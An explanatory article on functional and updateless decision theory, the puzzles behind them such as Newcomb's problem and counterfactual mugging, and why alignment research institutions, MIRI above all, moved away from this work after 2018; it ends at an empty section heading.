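# Why alignment research moved away from decision theory after 2018

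## Functional and updateless decision theory in the 2018 embedded agency list

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers, economists and statisticians work on rival theories, which give the same answer for nearly every practical choice. The theories give different answers in a few kinds of cases where somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or where a copy of the agent faces the same decision. These cases interested people working on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because other parties can copy a program, read its code and run it in advance. From 2009, a group of writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed two closely related theories for such cases, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional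 decision theory (FDT). In 2018, two MIRI researchers put decision theory first on a list of open problems about agents. Most theoretical work on alignment has since gone in other directions, and people in the field disagree about why.

### The embedded agent

The list appeared in October 2018, when Demski and Garrabrant began a series of illustrated posts with *Embedded Agents*, which contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pictures, and he can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing instead. He is outside the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. The action she ends up taking is itself a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the actions she won't take. She is smaller than the world and cannot hold a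 full model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve herself, but things can also go wrong inside her.

Standard theory describes Alexei, the agent who is separate from his environment. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Emmy is part of her environment, which Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency. An embedded agent has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as the environment.

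Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency into four problems. Decision theory concerns how an agent can optimise a world that contains it. Embedded world-models concerns how it can represent a world too big for it to model in full. Robust delegation concerns how it can build or become a far more capable successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment concerns how it can avoid producing parts whose goals work against the whole, as can happen when a search process finds other optimisers. They warned against treating these as separate projects, since all four arise because Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, is part of the world she acts in.

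The post lists three open problems under decision theory. An ordinary optimiser uses a function from actions to results to pick the action with the best result. Emmy, the post's embedded agent, doesn't have that function, only a world that includes her.

- Logical counterfactuals: how to reason about what would happen if the agent took action B, when it can prove from its own code that it will take action A. The supposition is then logically impossible, and no satisfactory theory of such suppositions exists.
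- Environments that contain copies of the agent, or trustworthy predictions of it.
- Logical updatelessness: how to carry UDT over to an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it already knows.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the full text of the series, adds extortion, coordination and reasoning about other agents in general, and refers readers to the 2017 paper on FDT for an introduction. So the entry assumes knowledge of a body of theory that was then about nine years old. Most of that theory can be explained with a few short puzzles.

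### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best known of these puzzles in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

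Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, conditional on her doing it, gives the best expected outcome. In symbols, she picks the act *a* that maximises

E[ V | x, a ]

where V is the value of the outcome, x is everything she has observed, E means "expected value of" and the bar means "given". Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Given that the agent takes B alone, the box is full with probability p, and she can expect p × $1,000,000. Given that she takes both, the box is full only if the predictor has made a mistake, and she can expect $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The one-box figure is larger whenever 2p × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, that is, whenever p exceeds 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. At 99% the comparison is $990,000 against $11,000.

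Causal decision theory (CDT), the more popular theory among philosophers, tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. She maximises

E[ V | do(a), x ]

The "do" is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. It sets the act directly, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of the choice, so the agent uses the same probability q that the box is full in both calculations. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The predictor's accuracy p does not appear in either calculation, so a CDT agent takes both boxes at any p, including p = 1. The predictor can foresee this and leave box B empty, so the CDT agent usually gets $1,000.

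Many philosophers accept that result but answer that the puzzle merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays agents for the act it predicts, regardless of how they decide on it, and that anyone can perform that act.

The smoking lesion problem is the usual argument against EDT, which looks better than CDT on Newcomb's problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. The textbook EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes because abstaining would not prevent cancer.

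In both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, a background fact decides the $1 million outcome, and one choice adds a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky argued that the two still differ. A CDT agent who is offered a binding contract to take one box before the prediction is made will eagerly sign, because signing raises her chance of the million. She will refuse a binding contract not to smoke, because signing does nothing for her health. FDT is an attempt at a single rule that recommends both taking one box and smoking.

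### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how the rule works. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A CDT agent treats the probability q that her twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too. The dollar amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

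An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. On the ordinary reading of a causal graph, someone who knows the full initial physical state of both machines has no further reason to connect their displays. But if she has not worked out the product, learning that the Mars display shows 56,088 will lead her to expect the same on Venus, because both displays depend on the answer. Yudkowsky proposed adding the unknown results of computations to the graph as nodes and treating the physical displays as their effects.

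An agent's decision procedure is a computation too. FDT tells her to choose as if she were setting the output of that procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Slightly simplified, she maximises

E[ V | do( FDT(x) = a ) ]

Here FDT(x) is the node for what the procedure outputs on input x, whereas a CDT agent would operate on the node for her own physical act. In the twin case, both prisoners' acts depend on that one node, so the only possible scenarios are that both cooperate, worth $1,000,000, or both defect, worth $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also depends on the node, since the predictor works from an accurate model of the procedure. The expected values are therefore the same as for EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The lesion does not depend on the node, because a lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning. So the FDT agent takes one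 box and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the right graph, so they assume it is given. The lack of such a method is the problem of logical counterfactuals on the 2018 list.

The theories can disagree even when the opponent isn't an exact copy of the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses smaller payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one side defects alone. If the opponent cooperates with a fixed probability p, CDT values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1. But if the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, whatever the agent chooses, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could face such a game with its own programmers, who understand it well enough to predict its choices with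 about that accuracy.

### Counterfactual mugging

An EDT agent takes only box B in Newcomb's problem because she can't see what is in it, and her choice is evidence about its contents. If she can look inside first, she takes both boxes. In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in B only if it predicts that the agent will leave A behind when she sees that both are full. Once an EDT agent sees the million, her choice tells her nothing more about it, so she takes the extra $1,000 in A as well. Because the predictor can foresee this, agents like her nearly always find B empty.

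*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a harsher case. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

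0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying is a pure loss. The agent will never see the $10,000, Omega will not come back, and no third party holds a contract that binds her. A CDT agent refuses, since paying causes only the loss of $100. An EDT agent refuses as well: given that the coin fell tails, paying goes with being $100 poorer and with nothing else. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of the forum where Nesov posted the problem, both agents would have agreed to the deal if somebody had asked them beforehand. Their advice to themselves depends on the hour at which they ask for it.

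UDT removes that inconsistency. It tells the agent to choose the policy that looks best from the prior, before any observation, and to follow it whatever she then observes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make, and the prior is the set of probabilities she starts with. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out. For each policy f the agent computes

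EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h)

The sum is over all possible histories h of the world, U(h) is the utility of a history, and M(f, h) is the probability that h occurs if the agent's algorithm implements f. The agent finds the best f once, then looks up the action it prescribes for what she observes. In the mugging, she uses the fact that the coin fell tails only to look up her action, not to remove the heads histories from the sum. The heads and tails histories therefore each keep half the weight. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so she pays.

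This works even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega predicts a person's response correctly with probability r, whether the person would pay or refuse, the policy of paying is worth r × $5,000 − $50 and the policy of refusing is worth (1 − r) × $5,000. Paying is better when r is above 0.505.

The prior matters far more, and UDT does not specify which prior to use, although it gives an answer for any of them. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second being, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If q is the prior chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − q) exceeds 10,000 × q, which requires q to be below about 0.33.

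Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a card game that needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws low, showing the card would reduce her loss to zero. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she always shows low cards, he will infer from her silence that a card is high, and she will lose a full dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25 cents whichever card she draws. To keep secrets, an agent holding a low card has to accept a small loss for the sake of a draw that didn't happen. UDT agents do so, provided that their earlier self could have foreseen the situation, which is a demanding condition for an agent smaller than its world.

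### From timeless to functional decision theory

Most of this theory took shape within a few months on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March of that year and the first statement of UDT to 13 August. Yudkowsky had been alluding for some time to an unpublished "timeless decision theory". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) saw little hope that it would appear soon and assembled an alternative from ideas circulating on the forum.

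Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. Returning Y affects every program that calls S or something logically equivalent to it. Dai treated the physical universe as one such program, with S running inside it. The algorithm picks the output with the best expected consequences across all the programs its preferences cover, without revising their probabilities in light of X. Dai used a placeholder called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for the hard part, estimating the consequences of a given output, and said that the problem behind it was open.

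This first version chose an output separately for each input. Dai soon replaced it with the version above, which chooses the whole policy at once. The change matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies are told they are number 1 and number 2, and they win a prize only if one picks left and the other picks right. Number 1 can't determine what number 2 will do by choosing only its own output, but choosing a policy such as "left if 1, right if 2" determines what both will do.

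Within a week of Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a summary of timeless decision theory, followed in 2010 by a long paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*. In the paper, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The theory already included FDT's central step, which is to intervene on the node representing the agent's computation. But as in older theories, the agent conditions on what she has seen. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin lands tails, she therefore leaves the branch with the $10,000 out of her calculation and refuses to pay. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the 2009 summary that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem he had left open.

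Academic philosophers had reached some of the same ideas on their own. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with arguing in 1994 for choosing by overall policy, Christopher Meacham with a decision procedure close to Dai's, and Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should treat her choice as the output of an algorithm.

The 2017 paper presented this work to philosophers under a new name, functional decision theory. Unlike timeless decision theory, its formula does not condition on the observation x, which appears only in the name of the node on which the agent intervenes, so the coin keeps its even odds. Yudkowsky and Soares use single actions in the paper but mention in a footnote that they prefer the version with whole policies. According to Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, they avoided the name UDT because it seemed unlikely to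 catch on and had come to mean several different things.

### Three separate choices

That exchange is the clearest account of how the theories relate. Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, two philosophers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Demski, Garrabrant and Rob Bensinger of MIRI what FDT implies. Carlsmith had been treating it as an updateless form of CDT. Garrabrant answered that the theories differ on three independent questions, which give eight possible combinations. The questions are whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or her body, whether she ignores or uses her observations when she values her options, and whether she compares options by conditionals or counterfactuals.

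| Theory | The agent identifies with | Observations | Compares options by | Pays the counterfactual mugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | her body | keeps them | counterfactuals | no |
| EDT | her body | keeps them | conditionals | no |
| Timeless decision theory | her algorithm | keeps them | counterfactuals | no |
| UDT | her algorithm | ignores them | conditionals, in Dai's preferred form | yes |
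| FDT | her algorithm | ignores them | counterfactuals in the 2017 formula | yes |

The MIRI side had no doubt that an agent should identify with its algorithm rather than its body. Garrabrant thought this was the central idea of the 2017 paper and that most decision theorists had never considered it, having always assumed that an agent is one physical object. Demski distinguished two versions of the algorithm view. An agent may think that she controls the present action of all her instances, or that she controls her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has not observed. Someone who understands only the first version can handle Newcomb's problem but still get confused when the boxes are transparent.

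Beckstead asked how closely another agent must resemble her before she can count its choice as her own, and how many extra votes, for example, her vote brings to a candidate. Demski suggested asking how strongly other voters' decisions correlate with one's own, and added that very few people let such theories sway their vote. This is a workable rule of thumb, but voters have no agreed method for estimating the correlation.

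Demski considered it an open question whether an agent should ignore its observations. He asked which prior an updateless agent should use, and whether a realistic agent has a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent belief states. At times he had thought the updateless approach doomed, which would leave theorists needing another way to justify paying the mugger. He also counted a version of FDT that updates on its observations as a legitimate member of the family, whereas Bensinger recalled that FDT was meant to be updateless in the 2017 paper.

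The MIRI researchers agreed least about conditionals and counterfactuals. The 2017 formula uses Pearl's surgery, but Bensinger said that the paper was meant to be neutral and used the causal style because philosophers would find it easier to follow. Dai wanted an agent uncertain about logical facts to work out the effects of its choice by ordinary conditioning, and Nate Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Garrabrant leaned towards Dai's view for an ideal reasoner, but expected that real agents, whose beliefs are never so orderly, would often do better with something like CDT.

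Demski doubted that causal and evidential decision theory differ as often as the textbooks suggest, and thought that they agree even on the smoking lesion. He expected an agent that learns from experience to end up acting the same way under either. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor knows the agent's next move better than the agent does, experimenting will not break the link between the agent's choice and the contents of the box, so the agent will learn to take one box. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, the agent's own knowledge of what it is about to do makes the prediction uninformative, and it will learn to take both.

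## How far alignment programs moved away from decision theory between 2018 and 2026

MIRI had already begun to put its main effort elsewhere when Demski and Garrabrant published their list in October 2018. It kept a small team on agent foundations, the research area the list belongs to, for almost six more years, but gave the work less support after 2020 and parted with the team in June 2024. Most of the people who developed the theories have turned to other work, and the newer theoretical programs in alignment mostly give decision theory little or no place. People still wrote about UDT and FDT throughout the period.

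### MIRI's research from 2017 to 2022

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it can reason, choose and trust its successors. It became MIRI's main focus in 2013. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing to work on the older agenda. In 2024, MIRI described these new directions as an "engineering-heavy" set of alignment projects that had been its primary focus from 2017 to 2020.

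Soares (2018) explained the new projects in *2018 Update*, a month after the embedded agency list appeared. He and his colleagues were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small, repeated corrections. Soares expected that AI systems built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align.

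Soares did not present the new work as a break with decision theory. Embedded agency was still "a major focus", and he counted timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (FDT) among MIRI's contributions to the field. He wrote that readers who weren't excited by FDT probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Both FDT and the new work were meant to produce what MIRI called deconfusion, the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Machine learning researchers were not using FDT, and Soares said they were not supposed to. He valued such theories for the understanding people gained by developing them.

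Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He thought that explaining half-finished ideas took too much time, that some insights might help others build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that risk. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and to get useful outside criticism. The policy also makes MIRI's publications a poor guide to what its staff did after 2018, because a short list of papers could mean either little research or a lot of secrecy.

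The public work still included plenty of decision theory in autumn 2018. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) pointed to several new posts on when CDT and EDT agree, and to two by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, comparing the theories. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a comparison of organisations for donors, described MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. A change in its priorities could therefore affect much of the theoretical work then under way.

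Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant the private search for an alternative to current machine learning, not agent foundations. Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in that search to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress had been too slow, given how soon he expected AI to reach human level.

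MIRI was more positive about its public theoretical work. The two pieces it found most interesting in 2020 were Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. MIRI connected both with decision theory. Garrabrant was looking for a better account of the order of events in time, which causes problems when an agent can act on predictions or proofs about its own actions. Infra-Bayesianism seemed applicable to many problems, including decision theory.

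Demski chose four of his own posts as highlights of that year. Three described a change in how he and some colleagues thought about utility, probability and norms. The fourth, which he called "a large-ish decision theory result", was a revised argument that a CDT agent can be led into a set of bets that is sure to lose money. So decision theory was still part of MIRI's public research at the end of 2020, although agent foundations had not been the institute's first priority for three years.

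MIRI later said it had supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research as a whole to late 2020 and 2021. A lack of money does not seem to have caused the retreat. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

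### The end of the agent foundations team

In January 2024, under its new chief executive Malo Bourgon, MIRI published a strategy with three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, public communication in support of that, and research. It expected to give research a lower priority than the other two. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It had also become a little more hopeful about governments because, after the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

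Soares and Yudkowsky went further than MIRI. They believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the general change of priorities in a footnote. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that could help regulators.

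In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, the first since July 2022, MIRI repeated that communication and policy now came first and that various technical research programs would continue. The *June 2024 Newsletter*, sent on 14 June, opened with MIRI's communications strategy and announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave MIRI at the end of the month to work as independent researchers.

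MIRI's explanation was mainly about time. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI systems improved, both became more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or letting it become an independent group that raised its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that parting ways made more sense. They praised the team's work and mentioned no fault in UDT or FDT. In a comment under the announcement, a MIRI staff member added that the leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter thought it good that the research existed.

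Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking with the team. An independent organisation could raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics and would not have to answer to managers who doubted its work. But the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda.

MIRI has moved further from technical work since then. MIRI (2025) told donors that technical research had been its main focus until about 2022 and that it now worked to warn the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. It put much of its effort that year into promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published in June, introduced a regular commentary on AI news that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction.

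### What the main authors turned to

Soares and Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2017 paper on FDT, have made the largest change. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In MIRI's accounts of its strategy, the two men's doubts concern alignment research in general and how little time remains for it. Neither cites a flaw in FDT there as his reason for leaving decision theory.

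Garrabrant kept working on the foundations of agency but changed his approach. Standard models assume that an agent is separate from its environment, as a player is from a video game. In his Cartesian frames framework, from 2020, that separation depends on how one chooses to divide up a physical situation. MIRI introduced the framework with Garrabrant's comparison of it to Pearl's reasoning about causes. A year later, in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he said he hoped that successors to Cartesian frames and the related framework of factored sets would make the question of CDT versus EDT go away. So he was still interested in the question but no longer expected to settle it by choosing between the two theories.

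Demski described his plans in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job. His main program was "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. The central difficulty is trust, because an agent can't predict in detail what something as intelligent as itself will do and has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the other's goals. Of the problems on the 2018 list, this is closest to robust delegation. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly what he was doing.

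Demski also complained about MIRI's secrecy. Years of secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and he suspected that the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research a lot, though some at MIRI believed otherwise. He planned to publish more and to hold some of his research calls in public. If he is right, the 2018 secrecy policy reduced how much theory MIRI produced, as well as how much outsiders could see.

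In 2023 Wei Dai, who had declined to co-author the FDT paper, published a list of problems that UDT leaves open. Kosoy and Appel found support elsewhere for their branch of the theory. The Israeli organisation ALTER (2024) reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and another researcher, Gergely Szücs, while MIRI was moving away from mathematical work on safety.

### Decision theory in later programs

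The firm Arb Research published its third annual review of technical AI safety in 2025, with a short statement of the aim of each line of work. The reviewers wrote most of these statements themselves, so the researchers might have worded them differently. The table covers the theoretical programs closest to MIRI's old subject.

| Program | Aim | Place of decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Clear concepts and mathematics for the building blocks of a plan to align superintelligence | A named building block, along with agency, optimisation and abstraction |
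| Tiling agents | Self-modification that preserves an AI system's goals | Absent from the stated aim |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth and others) | A theory of how systems learn concepts and how to translate between one system's concepts and another's | Absent |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy, Appel and Szücs) | A mathematical theory of agents, covering humans and AI systems, that defines what it means for two agents to be aligned | Absent from the stated aim, but a test case for infra-Bayesianism |
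| Heuristic explanations (Alignment Research Center) | Formal explanations of neural networks that predict when a new input will cause extreme behaviour | Absent |
| Game theory for AI agents | Realistic models of how AI systems deal with one another | Mentioned as an older approach that is too idealised |

The programs without decision theory have goals other than finding a rule of rational choice. Wentworth wants to know which concepts a system uses, so that people can inspect them or direct the system towards the users' values. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group founded in 2021, aims to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as one could by running it on many sample inputs. A researcher could achieve either goal without settling what to choose in Newcomb's problem.

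Kosoy's program is harder to classify. It aims to extend learning theory to agents that are part of a complicated world, and a good version of such a theory should also give sensible answers when that world contains predictions of what the agent will do. Decision theory is therefore one of several tests of the program.

Researchers who study the game theory of AI agents still work on some of the subject matter of decision theory, since strategic agents may well predict or resemble one another. But Arb Research contrasts their work with a traditional focus on "idealized decision-theory and individual agents". These researchers expect the first strategic AI systems to appear among many others and want models detailed enough to describe the group.

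### What the headcounts can show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the closest thing to a census, estimates the full-time staff of 70 technical organisations. In September 2025 it listed three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they make up 8 of 620 people, about 1.3%. It also lists MIRI under agent foundations, with ten people and a closing date of 2024, and again in a separate table of non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group with five staff.

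The tables overstate the loss to agent foundations when MIRI's team left, which they put at more than half its people. They mostly cover organisations, so a researcher who leaves one to work alone usually drops out of the count. Garrabrant left to work independently, and Demski planned to continue much the same research.

Each organisation also gets only one category. PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, appears as "interdisciplinary" with five staff. The agent foundations total therefore excludes Martín Soto's work there on logical updatelessness, one of the open problems on the 2018 list.

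The share of the field is an even weaker measure, because the field has grown so fast. The same analysis estimates about 300 people in technical safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. A team that stayed at ten people would have gone from 3.3% of the field to 1.7%. At the fitted growth rate of 21% a year, the field nearly quadruples in seven years, and a team of constant size ends up with about a quarter of its original share.

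The size of the field is also uncertain. A reader of the analysis objected that it measures employment at self-described AI safety organisations, and so misses much academic research. Its figures for companies may also be far too low. It counts 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, whereas Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, adjust the behaviour of models after their main training. If Arb's estimate is more accurate, the eight people in agent foundations are less than 1% of the field.

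In Arb Research's own review, the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They admit that they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough for a paper, which early theoretical problems often aren't. The series also began too late to provide a comparison with 2018. Neither source counts people who work on decision theory separately from the much wider field of agent foundations, so neither can show how much of the decline in agent foundations was in work on UDT and FDT.

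The evidence that decision theory lost institutional support is stronger than the evidence for any percentage estimate of the shift. In 2018 the largest organisation in the field paid a team to work on problems that included decision theory. By late 2025 the three remaining groups in the category had fewer people combined than MIRI alone was once reported to have, and Soares and Yudkowsky had moved to public advocacy.

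### Posts on UDT and FDT since 2021

Discussion on the forums continued without that home. At least eleven later posts link to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, not counting comments or duplicates: one from 2021, two from 2022, four from 2023, one each from 2024 and 2025, and two from July 2026. This sample is small and covers only posts that link to one conversation, but it includes at least one post from every year between 2021 and 2026.

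Several of these posts are about the details of the theories. Two posts from September 2022 argue that FDT defects in a realistic version of the twin prisoner's dilemma and that it is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT. *Open-minded updatelessness* followed in July 2023, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* in November. The post from February 2024 answers objections to "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the proposal that an agent has reason to cooperate with distant agents who make decisions in the same way.

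The debate picked up again in the summer of 2026. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* appeared on 8 July and *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* on 20 July. They received 61 and 59 points from readers' votes, compared with 171 for Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?*, which he was writing when he spoke with the MIRI researchers in 2021. Votes depend on how many people use the forum and how long a post has been up, so the gap is only slight evidence that fewer readers care about the subject.

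## The case that AI safety needed this research

In a strong version of the case for decision theory, researchers had to solve it before anyone built a superintelligent AI but could leave the question of what the AI should value for later. This view made decision theory the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety, and Wei Dai attributes it to Yudkowsky in *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*. A commenter on the post suggested that decision theory might come first because an AI that only enforces a lasting ban on dangerous AI, or only uploads human minds, would presumably need a sound way to make decisions, while its designers could do without most of ethics. Dai, who first stated UDT, counts the view among Yudkowsky's harmful influences on the field, though he admits that he benefited from it himself.

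MIRI's staff usually gave a different reason. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists decision theory under "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", next to realistic world-models and logical uncertainty. MIRI's staff said they did not plan to find the correct decision theory and program it into an AI, although the heading suggests that they did.

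### Removing confusion about good reasoning

In his 2018 post *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger wrote that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are all confusing, not because it was trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He took this confusion as a sign of holes in our best understanding of good reasoning. He later added that causal and evidential decision theory both give such strange and inconsistent advice that theorists may have misunderstood even what makes a decision right. He didn't mind if an AI came to reason well by accident, as long as people could see the properties that its safety depends on.

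Bensinger's main analogy was with probability theory. Someone who knew no probability theory might, with enough trial and error, build a machine that reasons about uncertain events. Evolution did so when it produced humans. But the builder would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which kinds of design were promising, predict how safe or capable a particular design would be, or trace a fault to its root cause. Bensinger thought developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would be in a similar position if they didn't understand counterfactual reasoning. He also compared the research to physics. Designing a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravity, but it is far easier for someone who knows the law.

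Bensinger's post also quotes a more mathematical argument by Soares. Let f be a function that takes the AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. In this framing, the whole AI problem is to find an input that makes f large. Soares wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to help with the search. Such a theory covers reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out. He also wanted a decision theory to pick the right f, since "if the AI takes that action" can mean several things.

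Newcomb's problem shows why the choice of f matters. The EDT and FDT versions of f are highest for taking one box, and the CDT version is highest for taking both. A better search algorithm doesn't change this, so it can't make up for the wrong f. This is a good reason to expect the choice of f to keep mattering as AI systems become more capable, at least for systems that choose by maximising an explicit function.

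A commenter under Bensinger's post, gsastry, suggested two other intuitions that MIRI might have. One is that an ideal reasoner is like a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine whose efficiency no real one can exceed. The other is that an agent is less capable if others can exploit it through a series of trades, so more advanced agents should come closer to the ideal. Either intuition would make a theory of ideal agents useful even to people who never build an ideal agent.

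Yudkowsky made a related argument in a Facebook discussion in 2018. He accepted that designers might get away with a CDT agent as a first AGI if it had a limited task, thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. But he thought they should still understand the more advanced theory so they would know which restrictions the agent needed. Similarly, he would have more trust in a programmer who understood a complicated sorting algorithm but chose a simple one because it was easier to debug than in one who chose the simple one because it was the best she could understand.

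### What would count as removing the confusion

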